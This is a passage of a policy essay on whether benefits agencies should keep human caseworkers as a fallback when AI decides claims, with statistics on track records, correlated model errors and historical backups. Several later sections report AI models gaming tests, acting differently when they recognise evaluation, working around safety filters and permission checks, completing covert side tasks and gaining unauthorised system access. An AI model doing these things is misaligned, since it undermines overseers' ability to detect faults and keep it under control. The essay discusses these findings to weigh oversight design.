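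### Losses that the equation leaves out

The equation describes how much skill people have, so it leaves out the skill an agency loses when they leave. Singh and colleagues point out that a job in which AI does most of the work builds little skill, which gives workers who can move a reason to go elsewhere. Fixed pay bands, which are common in government, make it harder to keep them, and the best caseworkers would probably find it easiest to leave.

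New staff may never acquire the skill, which is Bainbridge's point about the second generation of operators. In the simulation by Park and colleagues, newcomers arrive with the average skill of everyone else, but in a real agency, a junior caseworker starts with simple claims and takes on harder ones as she learns. If the AI decides all the simple claims, the agency has no reason to create junior posts, and after twenty years there may be no senior caseworkers either.

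Caseworkers also know things about particular claims that are not in the rules. Someone who has handled a claimant's file for three years may remember why an earlier refusal was a mistake, or that a certain clinic's reports leave out important details. Once an AI handles the file, nobody builds up this knowledge, and even an experienced caseworker who took over would have to learn every claim from scratch.

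The procedures may have changed as well. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that switching off an AI does not bring back the old way of working, because the organisation has rebuilt its workflows around the system and may have stored the AI's classifications in its records as if they were facts. His account is mostly theoretical, and he admits that nobody has documented how Amazon's recruiters worked after the company dropped a biased hiring tool. But the risk is plausible for a benefits agency, which over ten years might replace a claim form with a conversation between the claimant and the AI, and stop updating its caseworkers' manual. Legislators might also pass more complicated rules, since the AI could apply them at no extra cost. Even caseworkers who remembered the old job perfectly would then have to learn a new procedure.

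### How many claims could 200 people decide?

Even a fully skilled team could not keep up with the AI's workload. Suppose the AI fails and the agency calls on the 200 people from the budget example. As before, 4,000 claims arrive each day, and a well-practised caseworker can decide eight a day.

| Assumption added | Claims decided a day | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 work at full speed | 1,600 | 40% |
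| 15 percent are ill or on leave | 1,360 | 34% |
| 45 people sort claims by urgency | 1,000 | 25% |
| The rest work at half speed after years without practice | 500 | 12.5% |

Sorting claims by urgency also takes staff time, which is easy to overlook. At five minutes each, 4,000 claims take 333 hours to sort, a full day's work for about 45 people. The remaining 125 can decide 1,000 claims that day at full speed, or 500 if they are badly out of practice.

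Deciding 500 claims a day might be enough if the agreed minimum covers only claimants with no other income. If they are a tenth of all claimants, the team could decide all their claims and a hundred more each day. Everyone else would have to wait, and the backlog would grow by 3,500 claims a day. The team could therefore be a working fallback for a small part of the service, provided the agency had decided beforehand which part.

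But the AI's workload would probably grow beyond 4,000 decisions a day. Once a decision costs almost nothing, an agency has good reason to make more of them, such as by rechecking every existing award each month. If the total rose to 20,000 a day, sorting them would take 222 people, more than the whole team. Much of the extra work could wait in an emergency, and if the agency had kept its older software, staff could use it to find the urgent claims from the income on the claim form. But before the AI failed, someone would have to build a quick way for staff to separate the essential decisions from the rest.

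Reopening old cases after a systematic error can take much longer than a rate of eight files a day per caseworker implies. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims, and about 26,000 families faced false accusations. At 1,000 files a day, the 125 caseworkers would get through that many in 26 working days. But Frimpong recounts that by 2021, two years after the system's use ended, the government had paid redress to fewer than half of the recognised victims. Redress involves more than reading a file, so this does not prove that officials had lost their skills, but it suggests that people may need much longer to correct an automated system's errors than the system took to make them.

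### How a standby team becomes a paper fallback

Even if nobody leaves the standby team, its members can lose the skills they would need to take over from the AI. Ten years after an agency's director signs a fallback plan, all 200 caseworkers might still be there, but few of them could decide a difficult claim.

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke examined plans for cleaning up huge oil spills, evacuating the area around a nuclear power station and protecting civilians in a nuclear war. He called them "fantasy documents" because the organisations responsible had little or no experience of doing what the plans promised. The plans were still useful to these organisations because they reassured regulators and the public that somebody had the danger under control.

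Clarke thought that planners, without necessarily lying, often made an unfamiliar problem seem manageable by comparing it to a familiar one. For instance, they treated nuclear war as a very large natural disaster. A benefits agency could easily make the same mistake. If its staff had coped with two weekend outages, the director might assume they could also cope with six months without the AI.

Hardly anyone would have a reason to correct the plan. The caseworkers may not know how much they have forgotten, as the accountants' case suggests. A manager who reported the loss of skill would give the budget office a reason to disband her team. The director can tell the legislature that people are ready to take over, and legislators who approved the AI would be glad to hear it. Keeping the team on paper would also avoid an argument over abolishing it, so almost everyone would be happy with the arrangement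 until the AI failed.

Clarke's examples are extreme, though, and include nuclear war, which nobody can rehearse. An agency can hold a drill with the AI turned off, so a fallback that exists only on paper would be much easier to detect in a benefits office than in the cases he studied, if someone were willing to look.

### Could simulators and AI tutors keep people in practice?

The obvious reply to Bainbridge is that people can practise without doing the real work. Pilots already train for engine failures that most of them will never experience, and Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that computer simulators can maintain skills such as navigation. Casework should be even easier to simulate than flying, because an old claim file with the decision removed is almost the same as a live one. The agency would have millions of these files, and an AI could find or invent cases involving rare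 conditions that a caseworker might otherwise see once in ten years.

Practice has to be varied to be much use. In the experiment, pilots who had at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than those who had not. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines' training covered only a few familiar failures. Caseworkers who rehearsed the same twenty claims every year might similarly become good at only those claims.

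Studies of AI tutors have had mixed results. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, discussed by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, school students practised mathematics with AI. Those with unrestricted access did better than other students during practice, but worse in a later exam without AI. Students whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers did far better in practice, but about the same in the exam as students who had practised without AI. The harm from unrestricted access is less certain than it first appeared, because the finding depends on how the analysis accounts for students sharing a classroom. In a study by Lira and colleagues, people who practised writing with AI wrote better afterwards, even without it.

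These results suggest that an AI tutor can help if it makes people do the work themselves. But the studies tested learners, mostly over short periods, and do not show that a tutor could keep an experienced caseworker competent through ten years without real claims. The evidence from benefits offices is about help on the job. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to food assistance in the United States, mentions a randomised trial in which chatbots, when accurate, helped caseworkers answer factual questions. A standby team could use such a chatbot to look up rules that had changed since its members last decided a claim, as long as the chatbot did not fail along with the main AI.

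Staff who learn from an AI could also pick up its mistakes. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe a study in which medical trainees who received advice from a biased AI later reproduced its bias in decisions they made alone. Suppose a benefits agency trains its standby team on the past decisions of an AI that has been wrongly refusing claims for a certain lung disease. When the director discovers the error and switches the AI off, the caseworkers would refuse the same claims. To avoid this, the agency would need enough experienced caseworkers to decide a set of training cases independently of the AI.

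AI tutors may be most valuable in a long failure, when the team's main job would be to train several hundred new caseworkers. A good tutor could give each recruit hundreds of practice claims and immediate feedback while the few experts handled the hardest real claims. The agency would have to get the tutor from a different supplier and keep it on separate servers, or it might lose the tutor along with the AI.

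## Does a reliable AI, or a second AI, make human fallback unnecessary?

If caseworkers lose their skills while an AI does their work, and maintaining those skills costs money, an agency could reasonably decide to do without the skills. That might even be best for claimants, especially if a second AI could take over when the first failed.

### The case for cutting

Suppose the benefits agency's AI gets 2 percent of claims wrong and its caseworkers get 10 percent wrong. To keep fifty caseworkers in practice, the agency lets them decide a tenth of the claims, 400 a day. They make 40 mistakes a day, and the AI would have made eight on the same claims. Over a year, almost 12,000 extra people would get a wrong decision so that the agency could prepare for a failure that might never happen.

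The agency could avoid this by having its staff practise on old files, but it would then spend $24 million a year on 200 people who decide no real claims. Those people could instead help claimants who struggle to collect medical evidence, or the money could go to another service. If either use would prevent more harm on average than the standby team, keeping the team hurts people, even though nobody can identify them.

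Having staff take over from the AI can also do damage. If a fault tripled the AI's error rate to 6 percent, caseworkers who get 10 percent wrong would still do worse on each claim. If they were badly out of practice, all 200 of them together could decide only an eighth of the claims. The director should probably leave the faulty AI running while engineers repair it, but having a standby team might tempt her to switch it off.

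These error rates are invented, and the argument assumes that an AI's mistakes do no more harm than a person's. Two hundred caseworkers make scattered mistakes, whereas an AI might refuse every claimant with a particular lung disease and still have a low error rate overall. The argument also fails when the AI has stopped completely, because a claimant with no other income is much better off with a caseworker who is right nine times in ten than with no decision.

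### What people add to a better AI

An agency might have people and AI work together instead of choosing between them. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments on such combinations, measuring differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much results vary. On average, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points out that the result depended most on which was better to begin with. When people were better, the combination did better than either alone. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 worse than the AI's own. In one decision task cited in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent.

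The loss might have been limited to older systems, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that it disappeared when the researchers looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. Later evidence makes this less likely. The same three researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies. The new set of 420 papers hardly overlapped with the old one, but the pattern was the same. People did better with AI than without it, by 0.53, and the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. However, only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons measured the AI working alone, and results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular office.

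This is a good argument against having officials approve every decision of a better AI, but a much weaker one against fallback, because the experiments compared people with a working AI. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. They call this finding exploratory, but it suggests that agencies wanting to keep people involved should give them work of their own instead of asking them to check the AI's.

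### How much does a quiet record prove?

Officials who want to cut the standby team will point to the AI's record. If the chance of a serious failure is p every year, and one year's result doesn't affect the next, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A statistician can then ask how high p could be before such a run became implausible. The usual standard is 95 percent confidence, which rules out any p that would have given the run less than a 5 percent chance. The highest value that remains is

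p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Quiet years | Highest yearly chance of failure not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 49 | 5.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |

Ten years without a failure are compatible with an average of one failure every four years. The agency would need 49 such years to rule out a 6 percent yearly chance of failure, the level at which the standby team breaks even.

A supporter of cutting the team could fairly object that a budget should use the most reasonable estimate of the risk, not the highest value the record allows. The budget office's own estimate after ten quiet years would be only 5 percent. But that estimate depends on the office's starting assumption of one failure in ten years. If the office had instead started by treating every value of p from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, its estimate after n quiet years would be 1/(n + 2), a rule that goes back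 to the mathematician Laplace. It would then disband the team after fifteen quiet years instead of seven. The record is too short to show which starting assumption was right.

The AI's more than 14 million decisions in those ten years are excellent evidence about everyday mistakes, but the record is still short for judging the risk of a serious failure. Such a failure usually has one cause that affects thousands of claims together, such as a change in the law that the AI misreads, and a million claims decided before the change reveal little about how the AI will handle it. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined this problem using a safety system for a nuclear power station. They found that treating each trouble-free test as independent can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because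 software with a dangerously high chance of failure may still be very likely to pass a long series of tests.

Agencies could build a track record faster by pooling their experience. If 49 similar agencies each went a year without a failure, their combined record would cover as many agency-years as one agency's record over 49 years. This works for local problems, such as a bad installation. But if all 49 use the same model, a flaw in it could affect them all on the same day, so their combined record would be much weaker evidence than it appears.

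Safety engineers already require extensive evidence before they accept a product on its track record. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, cite a recommendation that the two most demanding safety levels require a million hours of operation, at least two years' experience with different equipment, and detailed records of even minor changes. A single installation would need 114 years to reach a million hours, while 57 installations could do it in two.

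Near misses, in which somebody catches a problem in time, are more common than serious failures, so they can provide evidence sooner. Suppose one near miss in ten would otherwise have become a serious failure. If the agency went ten years without a near miss, the highest plausible chance of a serious failure would fall from 26 percent a year to about 2.6 percent, low enough to justify cutting the team. But that ratio is a guess, and an agency whose staff can no longer judge a claim may record no near misses because nobody noticed them.

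Near misses can also make a system look more dangerous. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models were being tested without their usual cybersecurity safeguards and reached the internet because someone had misconfigured the test environment. After this and similar disclosures, the company raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

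### Why an update restarts part of the count

An AI's reliability record covers only one version, and versions change quickly. The system card for Fable 5.1 appeared on 1 September 2026, less than three months after the US export order took Fable 5 offline. At that pace, a new version would arrive before the previous one had completed even a year without incident.

A new version of an AI model may be better on average and still have new faults. In Anthropic's tests, one new model was less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit constraints or to report work as finished when it wasn't. But it more often followed instructions to state falsehoods that seemed harmless. An agency that had relied on how the old version handled such instructions would have had to test the new one.

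Some of the old version's record still counts, because the new version usually has much in common with it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much for a self-driving vehicle that moves to different driving conditions. With 200 trouble-free scenarios in the new conditions and no earlier record, the method gave 84.4 percent confidence in the vehicle's safety. Adding 1,000 trouble-free scenarios from the old conditions raised this only to about 89.9 percent. More of them would hardly have helped, because they could not remove the uncertainty about how far the old conditions resembled the new ones.

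If an agency carried over the whole record anyway, it would be slow to notice that the new version was worse. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) points out that, for engineering products, the more data there are on the old system, the longer the estimate takes to reach the new system's true failure rate. In the budget example, suppose the AI has run for twenty years without a serious failure, and then a new version fails seriously in its first year. The office's estimate would rise only to 6.5 percent, compared with 18 percent if it had restarted the count for the new version.

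### The failure that a record cannot reveal

AI safety researchers also worry about a system that behaves well until it holds enough authority to pursue other aims. A good record is no evidence against this if a sound system and an unsound one would both have produced it. Suppose an official begins with a 5 percent suspicion that the AI is unsound. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, her suspicion after a good record should be

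0.05a / (0.05a + 0.95b)

where a is the chance that an unsound system would produce such a record and b is the chance that a sound one would. If a and b are equal, they cancel out, and the suspicion stays at 5 percent whether the record covers one year or fifty.

In practice, an unsound system might make mistakes that revealed it was unsound. If it had a 10 percent chance of doing so each year, ten years without such a mistake would reduce the suspicion to 1.8 percent. Present models do misbehave in visible ways. Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs, apparently to finish the user's task rather than for any purpose of its own. The model was also among the best Anthropic had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. If later models improve at this, a clean record will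 become weaker evidence that a system is sound.

An AI's record of reliability also comes from years when people could still take over. If the AI's conduct depends on whether anyone could replace it, it may behave worse once the standby team is disbanded, and the record doesn't cover that situation.

This possibility is a reason for fallback, but a fairly weak one for a single benefits agency. If there is a 5 percent chance that the system is unsound, and an unsound system would act at some point in the next twenty years, the chance of failure averages about 0.25 percent a year. The standby team would have to save $9.6 billion in such an event to justify its yearly cost of $24 million. A failure confined to one benefits office would probably cost less than that. A failure that affected much of a government, or its armed forces, could easily cost that much, but the government would then need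 working fallback in many agencies at once.

### What could change the suspicion

Other evidence helps if sound and unsound systems would produce different results. Suppose a test flags 60 percent of unsound systems and 10 percent of sound ones. The official's 5 percent suspicion that the AI is unsound should fall to 2.3 percent if the AI passes and rise to 24 percent if it fails. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for an earlier model cites evidence including experience with previous models, monitoring of the training process, and tests of how well the model can keep secrets.

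Tests of behaviour are less informative if a model can tell them apart from real work. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models judge whether records of AI conversations and tasks came from a test or from ordinary use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For each of the three big American developers in the study, the newest model did better than the older ones.

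Evidence is mixed on whether models that can recognise a test behave differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reviews several studies. In one from 2025, models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned that they were being tested. In another, from 2026, such reasoning had little effect on models' answers. Anthropic likewise reported only modest effects on the behaviour of its Sonnet 5 model, although the model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use.

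Reading a model's responses for mentions of a test is not enough to tell whether it recognises one. Heidari and colleagues found that all six of their models distinguished tests from real use internally, yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses showed no sign of this. Researchers get further by altering the model's internal activity. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that after Anthropic suppressed signs of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model was in some cases more likely to misbehave. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then got it to behave in the test as it did with real users by adjusting its internal activity.

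These methods could do more than another decade without incident to change the official's suspicion, but they require access to the inside of the model. A benefits agency that rents its AI does not have this access, so it would depend on evidence from the vendor or outside evaluators. Evaluators cannot always provide it. One declined to assess whether a model was misaligned because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

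### A second AI as the fallback

A second AI would probably cost much less than 200 people. It could keep up with 4,000 claims a day, and lack of practice would not make it worse at applying the rules. The agency could use a model from another supplier, an older model from the same supplier, or simple rule-based software. Each would be useful only if it kept working when the main AI failed, so the main danger is that both fail from the same cause, which is called a common-mode failure.

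Different language models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. Replacing an old backup model with a more accurate one might therefore make the backup less independent of the main model.

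*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) may be the closest test to benefits decisions. The models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the fifteen models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right only 84.3 percent of the time, less often than the best single model.

Groups of people seem to judge more independently than groups of AI models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences were related. The models shared so many errors that they were equivalent to about two independent judges, while panels of people were equivalent to roughly twice as many. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average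 correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows why this matters. If two systems have error rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of cases in which both are wrong is

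p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected if errors were independent, and the second is the overlap added by correlation. Suppose both of the agency's AIs get 2 percent of claims wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on one or two of the 4,000 daily claims. With a correlation of 0.26, which Gorbett and colleagues measured between models from different families, both would be wrong on about 22.

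Choosing a second model from a different family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. Under a second method of reading the models' answers from their internal activity, that share rose slightly. The agency should therefore give the second model's accuracy at least as much weight as who made it.

Adding more models would not remove the overlap. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on 5.2 percent of the mathematics problems, though that percentage is uncertain because it represents only 17 problems. On science questions without multiple-choice options, all the models failed on 12.7 percent. Most of these studies used exam questions, and models may share fewer errors on routine claims. But a standby system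 matters most for the claims the main system gets wrong.

A second AI could still reveal many errors. In the example, the two AIs would disagree on about 116 claims a day, and one of them would be wrong each time. Deciding which one would take about fifteen caseworkers, each handling eight claims a day. They would be working on real and difficult claims, so a second AI might give the agency a reason to keep some experienced people.

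### Which failures would a second AI cover?

| Event | Second supplier's model | Older model, same supplier | Rule-based software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Yes, on separate servers | Only if the supplier's service still works | Simple claims |
| Supplier withdrawn | Yes | Only if the withdrawal spares older models | Simple claims |
| Cyberattack | Only with clean records | Only with clean records and a safe supplier | Simple claims, with clean records |
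| Systematic error | Partly; it may share the error | Partly; it may share the error | Simple claims |
| AI pursuing its own aims | Doubtful | Doubtful | Simple claims |

A second supplier is the best protection against an outage or a withdrawal. The State Department, for example, quickly moved from Claude to an OpenAI model.

An older model is a cheaper but less dependable fallback. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a software vendor's guide, describes a small example already in use, in which the older Opus 4.8 answers questions about cybersecurity or biology that Fable 5's safeguards flag. An agency could similarly switch a whole service to an older model. The export order of June 2026 named only Anthropic's two most capable models, so an older one might have kept such a service running. But President Trump's order that February covered all the company's products, so an older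 Claude would not have helped.

Rule-based software is the least capable substitute but probably the most independent. Engineers can read its rules and check each one against the law. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how assessors can use such checks to estimate the probability that a program has no faults, then combine that estimate with its record of running without failure. Freedom from faults might be realistic for a small program that calculates payments, but not for a language model, which people expect to make some mistakes. Simple software can still apply the wrong rule to every claim, and it cannot weigh conflicting medical reports.

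A second AI model gives less protection against systematic errors, even if the agency chooses it carefully. If the agency adapts both models using the same past decisions, both may learn the same mistake. Both will also read false information if attackers have altered claimants' records. A false record can mislead a caseworker too, but she can telephone the claimant's doctor, and the way she works does not depend on the agency's model supplier.

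If an AI pursued its own aims, its substitutes would be in doubt too, because evidence that one advanced model is unsafe is often evidence about others built in similar ways. An agency that switched from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's in July 2026, after learning that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test, would have learned within weeks that Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems. All these models were in security tests, not public services, so the switch might still have been reasonable, but somebody would have had to judge whether the replacement was any better.

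A second AI would therefore change the budget office's calculation a lot. If it could handle two thirds of serious failures, the yearly chance of a failure that needed people would start at 3.3 percent instead of 10 percent. The standby team would then fail the office's test from the first year unless it saved at least $720 million each time the agency used it. It might save that much, because the remaining failures could last for months and leave tens of thousands of old decisions to correct. But these failures are also the rarest, so the agency would have even less experience to cite when defending the team's budget.

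## Which manual backups have survived a better machine, and what else speaks against the prediction?

Some older methods have stayed in use for decades after a machine became better at the job. Three well-documented examples are the radio beacons that guide American aircraft when GPS fails, the second pilot in an airliner, and the paper ballot. These examples cannot show how often backups survive, because all three did, but comparing them with Loran-C, which was shut down, suggests what helped them last.

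### Radio beacons for aircraft that lose GPS

A VOR (very high frequency omnidirectional range) beacon sends a radio signal that pilots use to find their direction from the beacon. American air routes used to run from one beacon to the next. GPS lets aircraft fly straight between any two points, and by 2011 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to pay for fewer beacons. The FAA (2011) reported that it had 967 of them, that more than 80 percent were past their economic life, and that spare parts were getting scarce. Running them cost over $110 million a year, and replacing them all would cost more than $1 billion.

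The agency proposed to keep a smaller network rather than close it entirely, as the Coast Guard had just done with Loran. A pilot who lost GPS anywhere in the 48 connected states could still pick up a beacon from 5,000 feet above the ground, and would be within 100 nautical miles (about 115 miles) of an airport where the aircraft could land without GPS.

The early plans would have closed more beacons than the final one. FAA's *Discontinuation of VOR Services* records a plan from 2011 to close more than 400 by 2020. *A Minimum Operational Network (MON) of VORs* (2012), a paper from the website of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, outlines a network of 483 beacons. The FAA received 330 comments on its proposal and consulted the aviation industry and the armed forces. The final criteria, in FAA's *Provision of Navigation Services for the Next Generation Air Transportation System (NextGen)*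 (2016), protected the beacons the military needed and most of those in the western mountains. By July 2025 the agency had closed 200 beacons and planned to close another 102 by 2030, according to FAA's *Backup Navigation During a GPS Disruption* (2025). It intended to keep 594, over a hundred more than the 2012 paper outlined.

If running costs fall in proportion to the number of beacons, those 594 would cost roughly $70 million a year at 2011 prices, almost twice as much as Loran-C did. The FAA is also expanding a second backup, which airliners use to calculate their position from their distance to several ground stations. It plans 126 new stations by 2035, and 17 were working by July 2025. So the US government has kept one fallback to GPS and is enlarging another, thirty years after GPS became fully operational.

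Aviation law probably helped the beacons more than organised defenders did. AOPA spoke up for both the beacons and Loran, so its support doesn't explain why the beacons did better. American rules require commercial aircraft to carry two independent navigation systems, or one system and a backup good enough to reach another airport. If the main system uses GPS, the other must not. Many operators already met this rule with a VOR receiver and would have had to buy something else if the beacons had disappeared. Hardly any relied on Loran to meet it.

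Pilots also lose GPS fairly often. The FAA noted in 2011 that scheduled government tests regularly disrupt the signal in parts of the country, and by 2025 it was also worried about faked signals. Some aircraft without GPS still navigate by the beacons every day, though AOPA's *VOR Minimum Operational Network* warns that their routes may become less direct.

The pilots' readiness is less certain than the equipment's. In 2025 the FAA urged them to practise landing approaches with the beacons without loading the approach into their GPS, but pilots could ignore this advice. The network could also shrink again, since the FAA said in 2011 that it would consider closing more beacons once it had another alternative to GPS.

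### The second pilot

Airliners carry a second pilot partly to share the work and partly to back up the automation and the other pilot. Airlines pay the extra salary and pass at least some of it on to passengers, so a regulator can require two pilots without funding the second one from its own budget.

In 2021 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began to study whether airliners could fly with fewer pilots, citing the needs of the aviation industry as one reason. It considered two arrangements. Under the more cautious one, two pilots would handle take-off and landing, but one would fly alone at cruising altitude while the other rested. Under the other, a single pilot would fly the aircraft for the whole flight.

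Rutten, Zon and Roelen's *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (2025) assessed the risks of leaving one pilot at the controls for EASA, the European aviation regulator. The project concluded that with present cockpits, an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", as quoted in AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025). A lone pilot might fall ill or become drowsy, and nobody would be there to catch their mistakes. These problems also arose in the more cautious version, extended minimum crew operations (eMCOs), according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). EASA said it did not foresee single-pilot flights in the next decade.

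Pilots had campaigned against smaller crews throughout. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, argued in a paper for the United Nations aviation agency that automation could not make up for the missing pilot, and doubted that anyone could ever reduce the new risks to a tolerable level. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, called the findings a "reality check" but warned that the motives for smaller crews remained. Airport Technology's *EASA suspends single pilot operations* lists what EASA thought was missing, including better ways to monitor a pilot's health and manage workload. Manufacturers can work on everything on that list, so the association has reason to be wary.

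EASA kept the second pilot because nobody had shown that a machine could replace him safely. The prediction about AI concerns what happens after a machine has been shown to work, as happened with the flight engineer, who watched over the engines and other systems on large jets. The main American pilots' union campaigned to keep three people in the cockpit, but in 1981 a presidential task force found that two could fly the new jets safely, and manufacturers stopped designing airliners with a third seat. Flight engineers had a strong union and a cautious regulator, but still lost their jobs once the evidence showed that jets could fly safely without them. If an AI really does decide claims better than caseworkers, the flight engineer is a closer precedent than the second pilot.

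### Paper ballots

Many American counties gave up paper ballots and later had to bring them back. After Florida officials struggled to interpret punched cards in the disputed 2000 presidential election, Congress gave states money for new equipment, and many counties bought touch-screen machines that stored votes only electronically. In 2006, the machines in Sarasota County, Florida, recorded no choice for about 18,000 voters in a congressional race decided by 369 votes. There was no paper to recount, so officials could not tell whether the voters had skipped the race or the machines had failed. Florida passed a law the next year to return to paper.

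Other states took longer. In 2016, when Russia interfered in the presidential election, about a fifth of American voters still used machines that left no paper record. In 2018 Congress provided $380 million for election security, which states could use to replace these machines. The main campaigners for paper records were computer scientists and election security specialists, whose jobs did not depend on keeping paper.

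The Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026) estimated that 96 percent of voters in 2026 would probably cast a ballot with a paper trail they could check. Votebeat (2025) cites figures of more than 95 percent from the campaign group Verified Voting and about 98 percent from the Brennan Center for the November 2024 election. Louisiana has the only machines without a paper trail, according to PolitiFact, and has been trying for years to replace them despite political infighting and complaints from bidders.

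A state can keep paper ballots and still argue about whether they let voters check their votes. In Georgia, touch-screen machines print the ballot, and a scanner counts the votes from a QR code that voters cannot read. The state had to stop counting from these codes by July 2026. Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *State Election Board rejects paper ballots amid looming voting mess* (2026) reports that in May the board voted 4–1 against requiring all 159 counties to switch to hand-marked ballots, after warnings that it could face lawsuits.

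Most states have also restored less than a full fallback. Scanners still do most of the counting, and few counties could quickly count a whole election by hand. But officials use the paper ballots after almost every election. Federal law requires them to keep the ballots for 22 months after a federal election. The Institute for Responsive Government says that 49 states carry out audits, which may include recounting a sample by hand. A benefits agency could similarly keep the original evidence for every claim and have caseworkers decide a sample themselves, but it would need many more people to take over from the AI.

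| Backup | What survives | Cost | Main defenders | How nearly it was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOR beacons | 594 beacons, down from 967 | Roughly $70 million a year at 2011 prices | Pilots, airlines, armed forces | An early sketch kept 483 |
| Second airline pilot | Two pilots on large airliners | A second salary in every cockpit, paid by airlines | Pilots' unions | EASA studied solo flying for about four years |
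| Paper ballots | A paper record for about 96 percent of voters | Part of $380 million in federal grants in 2018, plus state and county money | Computer scientists, security specialists | Many counties had already abandoned paper |

### What would a benefits or tax office have in common with them?

People use all three of these backups in ordinary work. The second pilot helps fly every trip, voters mark or print ballots at every election, and some aircraft still depend on the beacons. Protection against a disaster that may never come is therefore not the only reason to pay for them. In the imaginary benefits agency, the AI decides all 4,000 daily claims, so the standby team would have no routine work. Much the same would be true of a tax office whose AI checked every return, though a few people in both offices might still hear appeals.

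Organised groups also argued for keeping each backup. Public employees often have unions, so standby caseworkers might have one too. A tax office would have a further advantage, because thousands of accountants and tax lawyers outside government apply the same rules every day. They would notice if the office could no longer discuss a difficult return with them, and the office could recruit some of them during a long failure. Benefits claimants have advice charities and legal aid lawyers, but these are fewer and have much less money.

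The biggest difference is in who can refuse a cut. EASA does not employ or pay pilots, and an airline cannot overrule it. A federal agency's own chief AI officer can waive the minimum practices for high-impact AI, and no outside body has to approve abolishing the standby team. A court might stop an agency from denying people a fair hearing, but usually only after someone has been harmed and sued. The FAA fits this contrast less neatly, because it both paid for the beacons and decided how many to keep. It still had to publish its proposal and answer hundreds of comments from people who knew how to use the beacons.

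The threats to elections and aircraft are easy to picture, and some are deliberate. Jammers block GPS, foreign governments try to break into election systems, and a crash can kill hundreds of people in a minute. Tax offices also have adversaries, since fraudsters would probe an AI for weaknesses and share what they found, and that might persuade a finance minister to keep experienced investigators. In benefits offices, however, fear of fraud has tended to encourage automation. Automated systems in Michigan and the Netherlands falsely accused people of fraud, and those people were the ones who needed protection. Their losses came one household at a time, and most of the public took years to notice.

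A tax office would therefore have a better chance than a benefits office of keeping people who could do the work, but neither would start with the advantages of an airline cockpit.

### Civil service law and unions

In many countries, a government that wants to dismiss 200 officials may have to give notice, consult a union, offer them other posts and defend its decision before a tribunal. These rules could keep a standby team in place for a few more years. The AI might fail during that time, which would remind people why the team existed.

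Layoff rules can even protect the staff who know how to work without AI. American federal agencies have traditionally given some preference to long-serving employees when they cut jobs. In an agency that had recently adopted AI, long-serving caseworkers would have learned to decide claims without it.

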